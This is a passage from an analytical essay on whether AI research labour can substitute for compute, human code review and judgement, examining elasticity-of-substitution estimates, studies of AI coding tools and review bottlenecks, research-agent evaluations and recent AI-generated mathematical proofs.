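T is training compute, and x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E in the production function changes the estimating equation to

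ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Data | Counting all research compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
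| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more frontier experiments. Allowing for uncertainty in the data raises the standard errors of the two main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42. Whitfill and Wu describe the robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but one gives a σ of 0.89, which makes labour and compute complements, and another gives 1.49, which is too imprecise to rule out complements.

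### Why the definition reverses the answer

The same purchases can give different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, depending on whether the second input is measured in compute or in frontier experiments. In one example, a company's staff and wages stay constant while the price of compute falls tenfold, and its research compute and the size of its training runs both grow a hundredfold. If the input is measured in compute, its price fell tenfold and the company used a hundred times as much, so σ is 2. If it is measured in frontier experiments, its price rose tenfold, because each experiment needs a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price. The company still runs as many experiments as before, so σ is zero.

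The choice between the two definitions depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu see merit in both. The data are better for the definition that counts all compute equally. But if that definition were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The way Whitfill and Wu constructed their data undermines this second argument. K is always a third of T, so compute per employee is T/(3H). Once T is also on the right-hand side of the equation, relative prices can explain only the number of employees. Adding T would therefore probably have changed the estimate whichever definition was correct. The fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio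 of research to training compute changed over time. The −0.10 is thus very weak evidence that labour cannot replace experiments.

The 2.58 estimate also has problems. AI companies bought more compute partly because they discovered that larger models work better and because investors gave them the money. They would probably have bought many more chips even if chip prices had stayed the same. The equation attributes all of that growth to the change in relative prices, which makes σ look higher than it is. Whitfill and Wu try to correct for such problems by using only the part of wage changes explained by local pay for skilled workers. They get 2.77 and 0.13, so the contradiction remains.

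Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, rightly call the findings inconclusive. The data rule out neither definition, and covering four companies over eleven years cannot make up for the missing records of how much compute each company used for experiments.

### From a small change to a thousandfold one

Even a precise estimate might not apply to a laboratory with a thousand times as much research labour. Compute per employee rose steeply between 2014 and 2024. Adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would instead lower it, leaving much less experimental compute per unit of labour than any of the four companies has had.

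In 2025, Matthew Barnett made a similarly long extrapolation for the whole economy. From the shift to working from home during the pandemic, he estimated an optimistic elasticity of substitution of about 10 between remote and in-person work. At that value, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about 300-fold. But the jobs that moved online in 2020 were the ones easiest to do from home, so they provide little evidence about whether remote work could replace in-person work in other jobs.

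A critic of Barnett's article also showed that an elasticity can start high and later fall. In the critic's model economy, buyers switch easily between the products of accounting firms and bricklaying firms, which gives the economy an initial elasticity of about 10. Within each firm, however, remote and in-person work are almost perfect complements. When remote work becomes cheap, buyers move to accounting, which uses more of it. After that shift, only the low elasticity within firms remains. A thousandfold increase in remote work therefore raises output to only about 2.3 times its initial level.

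A laboratory with a fixed 400 units of compute could hit the same limit. It might choose between theory-heavy projects, which need three units of labour and one of compute, and experiment-heavy projects, which need one unit of labour and three of compute. Every project yields one result, and all results are equally useful.

| Labour | Theory-heavy projects | Experiment-heavy projects | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
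| 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 800 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| 1,200 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 400,000 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Every four extra units of labour add one result, just as four extra units of compute would, until labour reaches 1,200 units. Beyond that, extra labour adds nothing. A thousandfold increase in labour therefore only doubles the number of results, and all of that gain comes from tripling labour to 1,200 units. An economist who observed only the range up to 1,200 units would conclude that labour and compute are perfect substitutes.

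Extrapolation can also make the bottleneck look too strong. Davidson notes that many economic estimates of the elasticity come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. He attributes the higher estimates to the time firms need to reorganise, following a hypothesis of Charles Jones. In the laboratory above, reorganising would mean inventing a kind of project that needs ten units of labour and only a tenth of a unit of compute. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks, but that depends partly on whether they have to test the new methods on the same scarce chips.

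### Getting more out of each experiment

The main reply to the compute objection is that research needs experiments, not a fixed amount of compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. The research organisation Forethought, which published a related report by Davidson and a co-writer, argues that algorithmic improvements could progressively speed up both experiments and training runs. If researchers can keep testing models of the same capability, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of tests their chips can run and the number of AI researchers those chips can support. Because both inputs double, research output doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for explosive progress is again λ > β.

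If every useful test has to use a fixed share of the laboratory's computing power, this reply fails, because better algorithms would make each test model more capable without letting the chips run more tests. This is why the gain cancels out in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version. A rise in x could still relieve the bottleneck, for example if AI researchers are better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. A fixed x, however large, changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion.

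More research labour can also go into choosing experiments and stopping failures early. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, perfect selection could raise improvements per experiment at most twentyfold. Going beyond that would require larger improvements or tests that use less compute. Early stopping saves compute only when the first part of a run predicts the rest. Both methods could therefore produce a large one-off gain but no further gains after that.

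Davidson uses history to argue that frontier-scale experiments are not essential to algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

A comment on Davidson's post notes that over 13 years, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while human research labour at the frontier grew by three or four. If labour and compute were strong complements, labour should by now be the scarce input, and adding AI researchers would help a great deal. This is a good argument against a very low σ for raw compute, but it has little bearing on frontier experiments, whose number has not grown.

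Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, which led him to think it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below tenfold. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. The threefold gap after a thousandfold increase is already large, although Davidson treats the difference as minor in the early stages. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year.

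### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues found that most measured algorithmic gains depended on scale, which weakens Davidson's historical argument. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team estimated efficiency gains in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. Progress at the frontier may therefore have looked steady partly because training runs kept growing.

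Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is AI capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then changes nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit. This limit would hold even for an AI researcher that never needed an experiment. It could work out the best algorithm by pure thought and still lack the chips to train a model that makes good use of it.

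The dependence on scale could itself result from growing budgets. Companies that expect ten times more compute next year have much more reason to look for algorithms that work well at that scale than to perfect small training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for different algorithms, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible this way. Gundlach's data cannot show how fast that search would progress, because they come from a period when leading companies were rapidly scaling up their training runs.

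### How laboratories could measure it

In the most direct test that Cunningham and colleagues propose, an AI company would randomly give its research teams extra staff, extra compute for experiments, both or neither. This would remove the main weakness of the historical data, which is that successful companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time. The test would be expensive, and the teams would have to keep their results to themselves for a while, because if a team with little compute could copy what a better-equipped team had learned, compute would look less necessary than it is.

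Running the test with AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. A company can give one team of AI agents a thousand times the inference budget of another. That difference is close to the change forecasters care about and far larger than the company could achieve by hiring. But the result would apply only to the AI system tested. If an agent ran out of good ideas after an hour, extra labour would look useless, even if a better agent could have used the time to design experiments that need less computing power.

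The cheapest method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answer for doubling both measures duplicated work, since λ is below one if progress less than doubles. The table shows the expected answers to the other two questions, and to the same questions about tenfold increases, if λ is one, compute has two-thirds of the weight and the present mix is balanced.

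| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Ten times the researchers | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.15 | 4.6 |
| Infinite | 1.33 | 1.67 | 4 | 7 |

Except when σ = 0, the answers for a doubling are too close together for a manager's guess to distinguish them. The answers for a tenfold increase are much further apart, but few managers have experienced a change of that size. The Gemini researcher's guess of a fivefold gain from ten times the compute is closest to the row for σ = 1, but it is one person's remark, and it would match a different σ if compute were given a different weight.

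None of these three tests would show whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree. To test that, researchers would have to check how many improvements discovered in small training runs still help as the runs get larger. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would supply part of the answer. University groups could do the smaller runs, but the last comparison requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

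## What the use of AI in software and AI research shows so far

AI has sped up the writing of code far more than anything else software developers do, which makes software the closest thing to a direct test of substitutability. If coding could replace the other steps, a team whose AI writes several times as much code should also finish much more software, because it could replace some of the slower work with more coding. If the steps are complements, the amount of finished software should grow by less than the amount of code, and work should pile up at the steps that people still have to do.

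Trials of single tasks can't settle whether research tasks are perfect substitutes, because a test of that has to follow the work past the first step. Their results also conflict. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists controlled experiments in which AI made developers 21 to 56 per cent faster, but also a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with it.

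### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. The study covers three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, sync agents edit files while the developer watches, and async agents complete an assigned task on their own. Demirer and colleagues paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output over the next 30 weeks.

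On GitHub, a developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then opens a pull request so others can review them. A release is a version of the program packaged for users. The table gives the gain at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
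| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Together, the three tools raise commits by about 180 per cent and the number of projects a developer works on by 50 per cent. Releases rise by 30 per cent, excluding async agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without async agents, commits rise by about 140 per cent, more than four times the gain in releases.

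A shrinking gain doesn't rule out perfect substitution by itself. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as checking the code or deciding which changes belong together. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of G and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

( θ G^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ )^(σ/(σ−1))

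Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the previous stage's output and human effort, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage's output first rises by 1 per cent. Since θ is below one, some of the gain disappears at every stage, and σ determines only how much.

Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so Demirer and colleagues looked for the values of θ and σ that best match the autocomplete figures. They found a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25. The next table shows what different values of σ imply for releases when θ is 0.75.

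| σ | Gain in releases from 228% more code | Gain in releases from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 33% | No limit |
| Infinite | 54% | No limit |

The measured gain was 10 per cent, about a fifth of what perfect substitution predicts. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.25, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent, yet sync agents raised them by 20 per cent. Either these agents also help with later stages, as Demirer and colleagues believe, or σ is higher than 0.25.

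The estimate of 0.25 also depends on θ being the same at every stage. When σ is 1, each stage passes on a fraction θ of the log gain. In the autocomplete data, θ would then be 35 per cent from lines to files, 75 per cent from files to commits and 34 per cent from commits to pull requests, after which the gain barely changes. If θ really varies this much, a σ of 1 fits the data about as well as 0.25. Demirer and colleagues call their estimate suggestive and do not claim to have identified the true production function. Their data are good evidence against perfect substitution but much weaker evidence for strong complementarity.

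### A company that doubled its output of code

Code review is one of the later stages that people have mostly done themselves. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. He and colleagues obtained the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

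Some of that increase reflects changes that affected everyone at the company. He and colleagues therefore compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of AI use. They consider this an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

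The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

As the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that a person commented on in writing rose by only about two-thirds, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

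Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision, so the delay was probably due more to busy reviewers than to bad code.

Work therefore piled up at human review, as expected if coding and review are complements. The company's response is harder to interpret. It handed review to an AI system, which substitutes AI for people within a task but doesn't show that more code can replace review. It also skipped some review. If the software is just as good, careful human review was less necessary than it seemed, but if the software is worse, the number of pull requests overstates what the developers achieved.

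The available evidence on quality is reassuring but limited. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures do not capture serious failures in use, or code that works today but will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some harm to quality.

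*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that there are now more AI-assisted pull requests across organisations than human reviewers can handle. Some developers consider human review the obstacle to faster progress, while others want a person to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to an extreme, telling its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

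### Research agents that can do the engineering

AI research involves a lot of software engineering, but also deciding what to build and interpreting the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tests both kinds of work with what it calls shadow evaluations, in which an AI agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Leading agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

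This is close to an ideal test of substitutability. The agents had plenty of engineering but were short of something else, and the engineering did not make up for the shortage. But the result doesn't show that σ is below one, because a task can also be essential when σ is exactly one. The sample is also only two papers, and researchers who have spent months on one answer may undervalue a different answer.

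In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tries to identify what AI-produced economics research lacks. The study compares 41 economics papers from two leading journals with 912 that AI systems produced from start to finish in a University of Zurich project. The systems chose a policy question, found data, analysed them and wrote up the results.

Li scored ideas and execution separately. For ideas, he reduced each paper to a summary of 120 to 150 words, and two language models trained on past publication decisions estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. The average estimate was 47 per cent for the human papers and 16.5 per cent for the AI papers. Another language model graded the execution of the full papers on a scale from 1 to 5. The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84.

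Li attributes 71 per cent of the quality gap to ideas and 29 per cent to execution. These shares come from expressing each gap in standard deviations, 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, and dividing each by their sum. They depend on how widely each method's scores vary, so they don't show how much the AI papers would improve if people supplied the ideas.

The comparison is also unfair to the AI systems, because a journal had already selected the human papers but not the AI papers. The AI papers may also be similar partly because of the Zurich project's instructions. Three-quarters of the AI papers estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in places that adopted it with changes in places that didn't. The project searches for policy changes that suit this method, so a different search might have produced more original questions.

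Seven of the 912 AI papers, or about one in 130, scored higher than the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If AI papers cost almost nothing, a university could generate 13,000 and keep the hundred or so that met this standard. But someone would have to find them, which is the checking problem again. There would still be about 130 papers to search for each good one, however many the university generated.

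Repeating the same work brings diminishing returns in AI research too. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* reports their estimate that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but that running an agent twice would not yield two weeks' worth. A forecaster who counted every run as another week of labour would then overestimate X, the supply of AI research labour, even for a task that AI can do.

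Iyer concludes that research taste, the ability to recognise a promising question, is the main bottleneck. The studies of agents and of economics papers fit that view, but neither isolates taste from other abilities. An agent might choose a good question and still fail because it misreads an unexpected result or gives up on an approach that needed another day of work.

### What AI companies report about themselves

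AI companies have far better data on their own research than outsiders do, but their published figures are hard to use. Tadepalli notes that each leading developer reports different statistics, and that there is no agreed measure of how much AI research has been automated. The companies also choose what to publish and have an interest in making their products look good.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how fast a project moves. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent, but their main estimate was that AI raised each developer's output by 46 per cent. A developer who lets AI write a program still has to explain what the program should do, read the result and fix the mistakes.

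Figures on AI use have a similar weakness because they measure an input. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but this doesn't show how much research the increase produced. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending per developer on the coding agent Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

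The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview does concern output, but staff may have been thinking only of the work they use the model for. Suppose that work was originally half of the total and the fourfold figure is accurate for it. Total output then rises 1.6-fold if the two halves are perfect complements, 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, twofold if σ is 1, and fourfold only if they are perfect substitutes. People also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early studies of autocomplete that He and colleagues cite, developers thought well of the tools even where researchers measured little or no effect.

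Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share without revealing much. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency improves inside these companies, how they divide research spending among people, data, experimental compute and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The spending data would be the most useful for estimating how well these inputs substitute for one another, especially if they covered the years before and after coding agents arrived.

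### Other explanations for the gap

Gains could also shrink between code and finished software for reasons that have little to do with complementarity, such as delay. A developer who writes twice as much code in March may not release it until autumn. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the effect on releases grows gradually after adoption. At the company in He and colleagues' study, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. Part of the gap in the GitHub data may therefore close without any change in the tools.

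The two studies disagree about why the effects grow. Demirer and colleagues credit better AI models, because the gains of early Claude Code users jumped after a new model came out, whereas the gains from autocomplete stayed flat while its model stayed the same. The study by He and colleagues finds that output rises with a developer's accumulated use. But it cannot separate this from the effect of new models, and a made-up release date in a month without a launch shows as large an effect as the real dates. Autocomplete is also a poor comparison, since users have much less to learn about accepting a suggestion than about directing an agent.

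Another possibility is that much of the extra code has little value. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. These apps resemble the "Cadillac tasks" described earlier, which people take up only once they become quick. If a developer's extra code goes into a program nobody wanted, the program's unpopularity isn't evidence of a bottleneck in production.

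But users have limited time to discover new apps, so even good ones may go unnoticed. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell the two explanations apart. Users' limited attention would be a bottleneck for the software industry but not for an AI laboratory, which can use a better training algorithm as soon as it has tested it.

The measures probably exaggerate how much the gain shrinks. Many teams release software on a schedule, and a monthly release with twice as many new features still counts as one. Pull requests can also grow, as they did at He and colleagues' company, where the median went from 35 changed lines to 61, so counting pull requests understates the growth in code. AI may also write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, which inflates the number of lines.

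Demirer and colleagues' percentages also weight hobbyists and professionals equally. Sync agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active quarter. Weighting each group by its earlier activity gives a gain of about 70 per cent, well below the headline figure of 109 per cent. Part of the gap between commits and releases could come from occasional programmers who now write far more code but rarely publish it.

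People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products that don't involve AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23 per cent, some of which may be a real benefit of the tool. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain the 109 per cent gain in commits, but they could account for a good part of the 20 per cent gain in releases. The gain in releases was 29 per cent for users of Claude Code and close to zero for users of the other two agents, and the data don't show whether the tools or their users made the difference.

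The last explanation is that companies reorganise slowly. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Newer code may be easier for AI to work with, in which case the gain will spread as companies rewrite their old systems. But this company moved most of its review to AI within months, so at least some reorganisation takes far less time than the decades factories needed to adapt to electricity.

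None of these explanations accounts for the pressure on code review. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company faced twice as many pull requests while the company was pushing to raise output, which is hard to explain unless new code still needed their attention.

### Why these studies don't provide a value for σ

Before the target, He and colleagues' company had about 2.6 pull requests for each one that drew a written comment from a person. By April 2026 it had 4.8, so the ratio of code to careful review rose 1.86-fold. Estimating σ from this ratio requires knowing how much faster writing a pull request had become relative to reviewing one, which the study doesn't measure. If it had become twice as fast, σ is about 0.9, and if it had become ten times as fast, σ is about 0.27.

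The answer also depends on whether AI reviews count as review. If an AI review is as good as a human one, the company did more reviewing per pull request in 2026 than before, and the ratio of code to review fell. Anyone who calculated σ from the 1.86-fold rise would then be mistaking the automation of review for a willingness to do without it.

Demirer and colleagues report a σ of 0.25 between code and the human effort that turns it into software, but other pairs of research tasks, such as choosing a question and testing the answer, may be easier or harder to substitute for each other. Their model also holds human effort at later stages fixed, although developers who save time on coding can spend it on review.

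The studies of research agents are even less informative about σ. The shadow evaluations cover only two cases and don't record output for different mixtures of tasks. Li compares the quality of ideas and execution but doesn't vary one while holding the other fixed. A better test would combine human ideas with AI execution and AI ideas with human execution, and have experts grade the papers blind. Even this wouldn't be enough to estimate σ, because it would measure quality at one moment and not how much additional execution could make up for a weaker idea.

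A company could better estimate σ by giving AI coding tools to randomly chosen research teams and recording how many hours each team spends on each task before and after. The formula for the total gain connects the change in time shares to σ. Teams would have to log their time honestly and have several months to adjust, and the company would have to keep them from using AI for other tasks, which is becoming difficult.

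### The remaining steps are changing too

Each new generation of coding tools has helped with later steps than the one before. Autocomplete helps only with writing code. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to autocomplete and then applied it to sync agents. It underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds, which they attribute to the agents helping with more than writing lines of code. Async agents raise the number of pull requests by 72 per cent, about twice their effect on commits, because they can prepare whole pull requests. AI review spread even faster at the company that He and colleagues studied, though researchers have only begun to test how well it works.

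These changes raise the automated share, α, which raises the ceiling on research capacity. Even if σ is 0.25, the ceiling rises from about 22 times the human staff at 90 per cent automation to about 460 times at 99 per cent, provided people can move to the remaining tasks.

Progress on code review is only partial evidence that this will happen in research. Developers can test a program, so they can find out fairly quickly whether an AI reviewer misses obvious errors. There is no such test for choosing a research direction. In the shadow evaluations, the agents got stuck even though they could already do all the engineering.

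## Experiments, trials and judgement in other sciences

An AI agent that writes code can run it and find out in seconds whether it works. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug slows a lung disease has to treat patients and measure their breathing for months. How far AI labour can replace the rest of research therefore varies by field, depending on which tasks a result requires and why AI can't yet do some of them.

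### Discovery as a search

Agrawal and colleagues treat science as a search through far more possible questions, ideas, designs and tests than anyone could try. AI helps because a model trained on past results can predict which candidates are worth trying. In one of their examples, AI screened a large range of compounds and picked out a possible antibiotic against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a particularly troublesome bacterium. They see the greatest potential so far in the design stage, where the possibilities are too complex for people to grasp but researchers have plenty of real or simulated data to train a model.

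Where data are sparse, they expect researchers to rely on judgement, which they define as the ability to tell what a real or imagined state of the world would mean, practically and morally. They assume AI will find this hard for about ten years, though they don't rule out that it will eventually learn.

Choosing better candidates to test reduces the number of experiments needed in other sciences, as it does in AI research. If one compound in 1,000 kills a bacterium, a laboratory needs 1,000 tests on average for each success, but only 50 if AI can pick out a group in which one in 50 works. Even if AI chooses perfectly, the laboratory needs one test to confirm that the compound works.

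Selection also reduces the number of tests without changing how long each one takes. Running 50 tests instead of 1,000 saves money and lets a laboratory work on more bacteria, but a laboratory that can run all 1,000 at once finds this particular antibiotic on the same day.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to grow crystals or recruit patients, so AI could in principle do nearly all of their work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. They also report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 families and solutions to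 special cases for another 27 per cent. That is about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems attempted.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Readers had only the written text for the others, some 216 families. The next day, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three more, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean verification.

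Checking those texts is slow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check, because grading written proofs by hand is laborious and error-prone, and AI graders aren't reliable on advanced material. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

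This bottleneck may not last, because AI can also translate proofs into Lean. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

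The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it in November as about 17 million lines of Lean. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need about 85 years of full-time work to read them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an independent check that finished within a day of the announcement:

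- Lean compiled all 175,187 files without an error.
- The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contained no hidden assumption.
- Lean's kernel, the small program that enforces the rules of logic, accepted every file a second time.
- A kernel that other programmers had written independently accepted the 1.5 million or so definitions and statements on which the theorems depend.

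People still had to check that the theorems in Lean state what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This required them to understand only five statements and the definitions behind them, and that work doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Lean has thus moved most of the checking from people to machines.

| Result (2026) | AI's part | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | 88 hours to solve, 17 to formalise and verify | Showed, four weeks later, that the Lean proof and the written paper differ |
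| Yang–Mills theory, October | Written proof of 1,147 pages and about a million lines of Lean | Five physicists took two weeks to confirm that the Lean version addresses the right problem |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | About six weeks of work, with a mathematician directing the search | Verified it within a day, and began to work out an explanation |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes case. The mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team found it, thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn how the verified proof works would still have wasted some of that time.

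AI has shortened the task of understanding less than any other. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in his own proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but the guide assumes 13 hypotheses without proving them. The physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result don't claim to fully understand it either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes a proof that human experts did manage to understand, but presents it as an exception among recent AI proofs.

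Whether people's slow reading holds mathematics back depends on what counts as its output. If the aim is to establish which statements are true, slow reading limits very little, because AI can use one verified theorem to prove the next whether or not a person has understood it. If the aim is for mathematicians to have new ideas they can use elsewhere, a million lines of Lean are closer to raw material, which mathematicians still have to understand. The same release can therefore be a huge speed-up by the first measure but only a modest one by the second.

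Choosing the questions may not stay a human task for long. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own problems, because the problems were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Still, Buzzard's seven relevant manuscripts out of 30 suggest that posing solvable questions is easier than posing interesting ones.

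Experts have also been poor at predicting which problems would resist AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the official Yang–Mills problem, now guesses that its unsolved second half is "pretty far off". He told Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that AI could draw on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s for the first half, but that he knows of nothing similar for the second. He also thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the first half by the 1990s, which implies that more labour of the same quality would have been enough. That is much easier to believe of a difficult programme somebody has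 already mapped out than of a problem nobody knows how to begin.

### Structural biology

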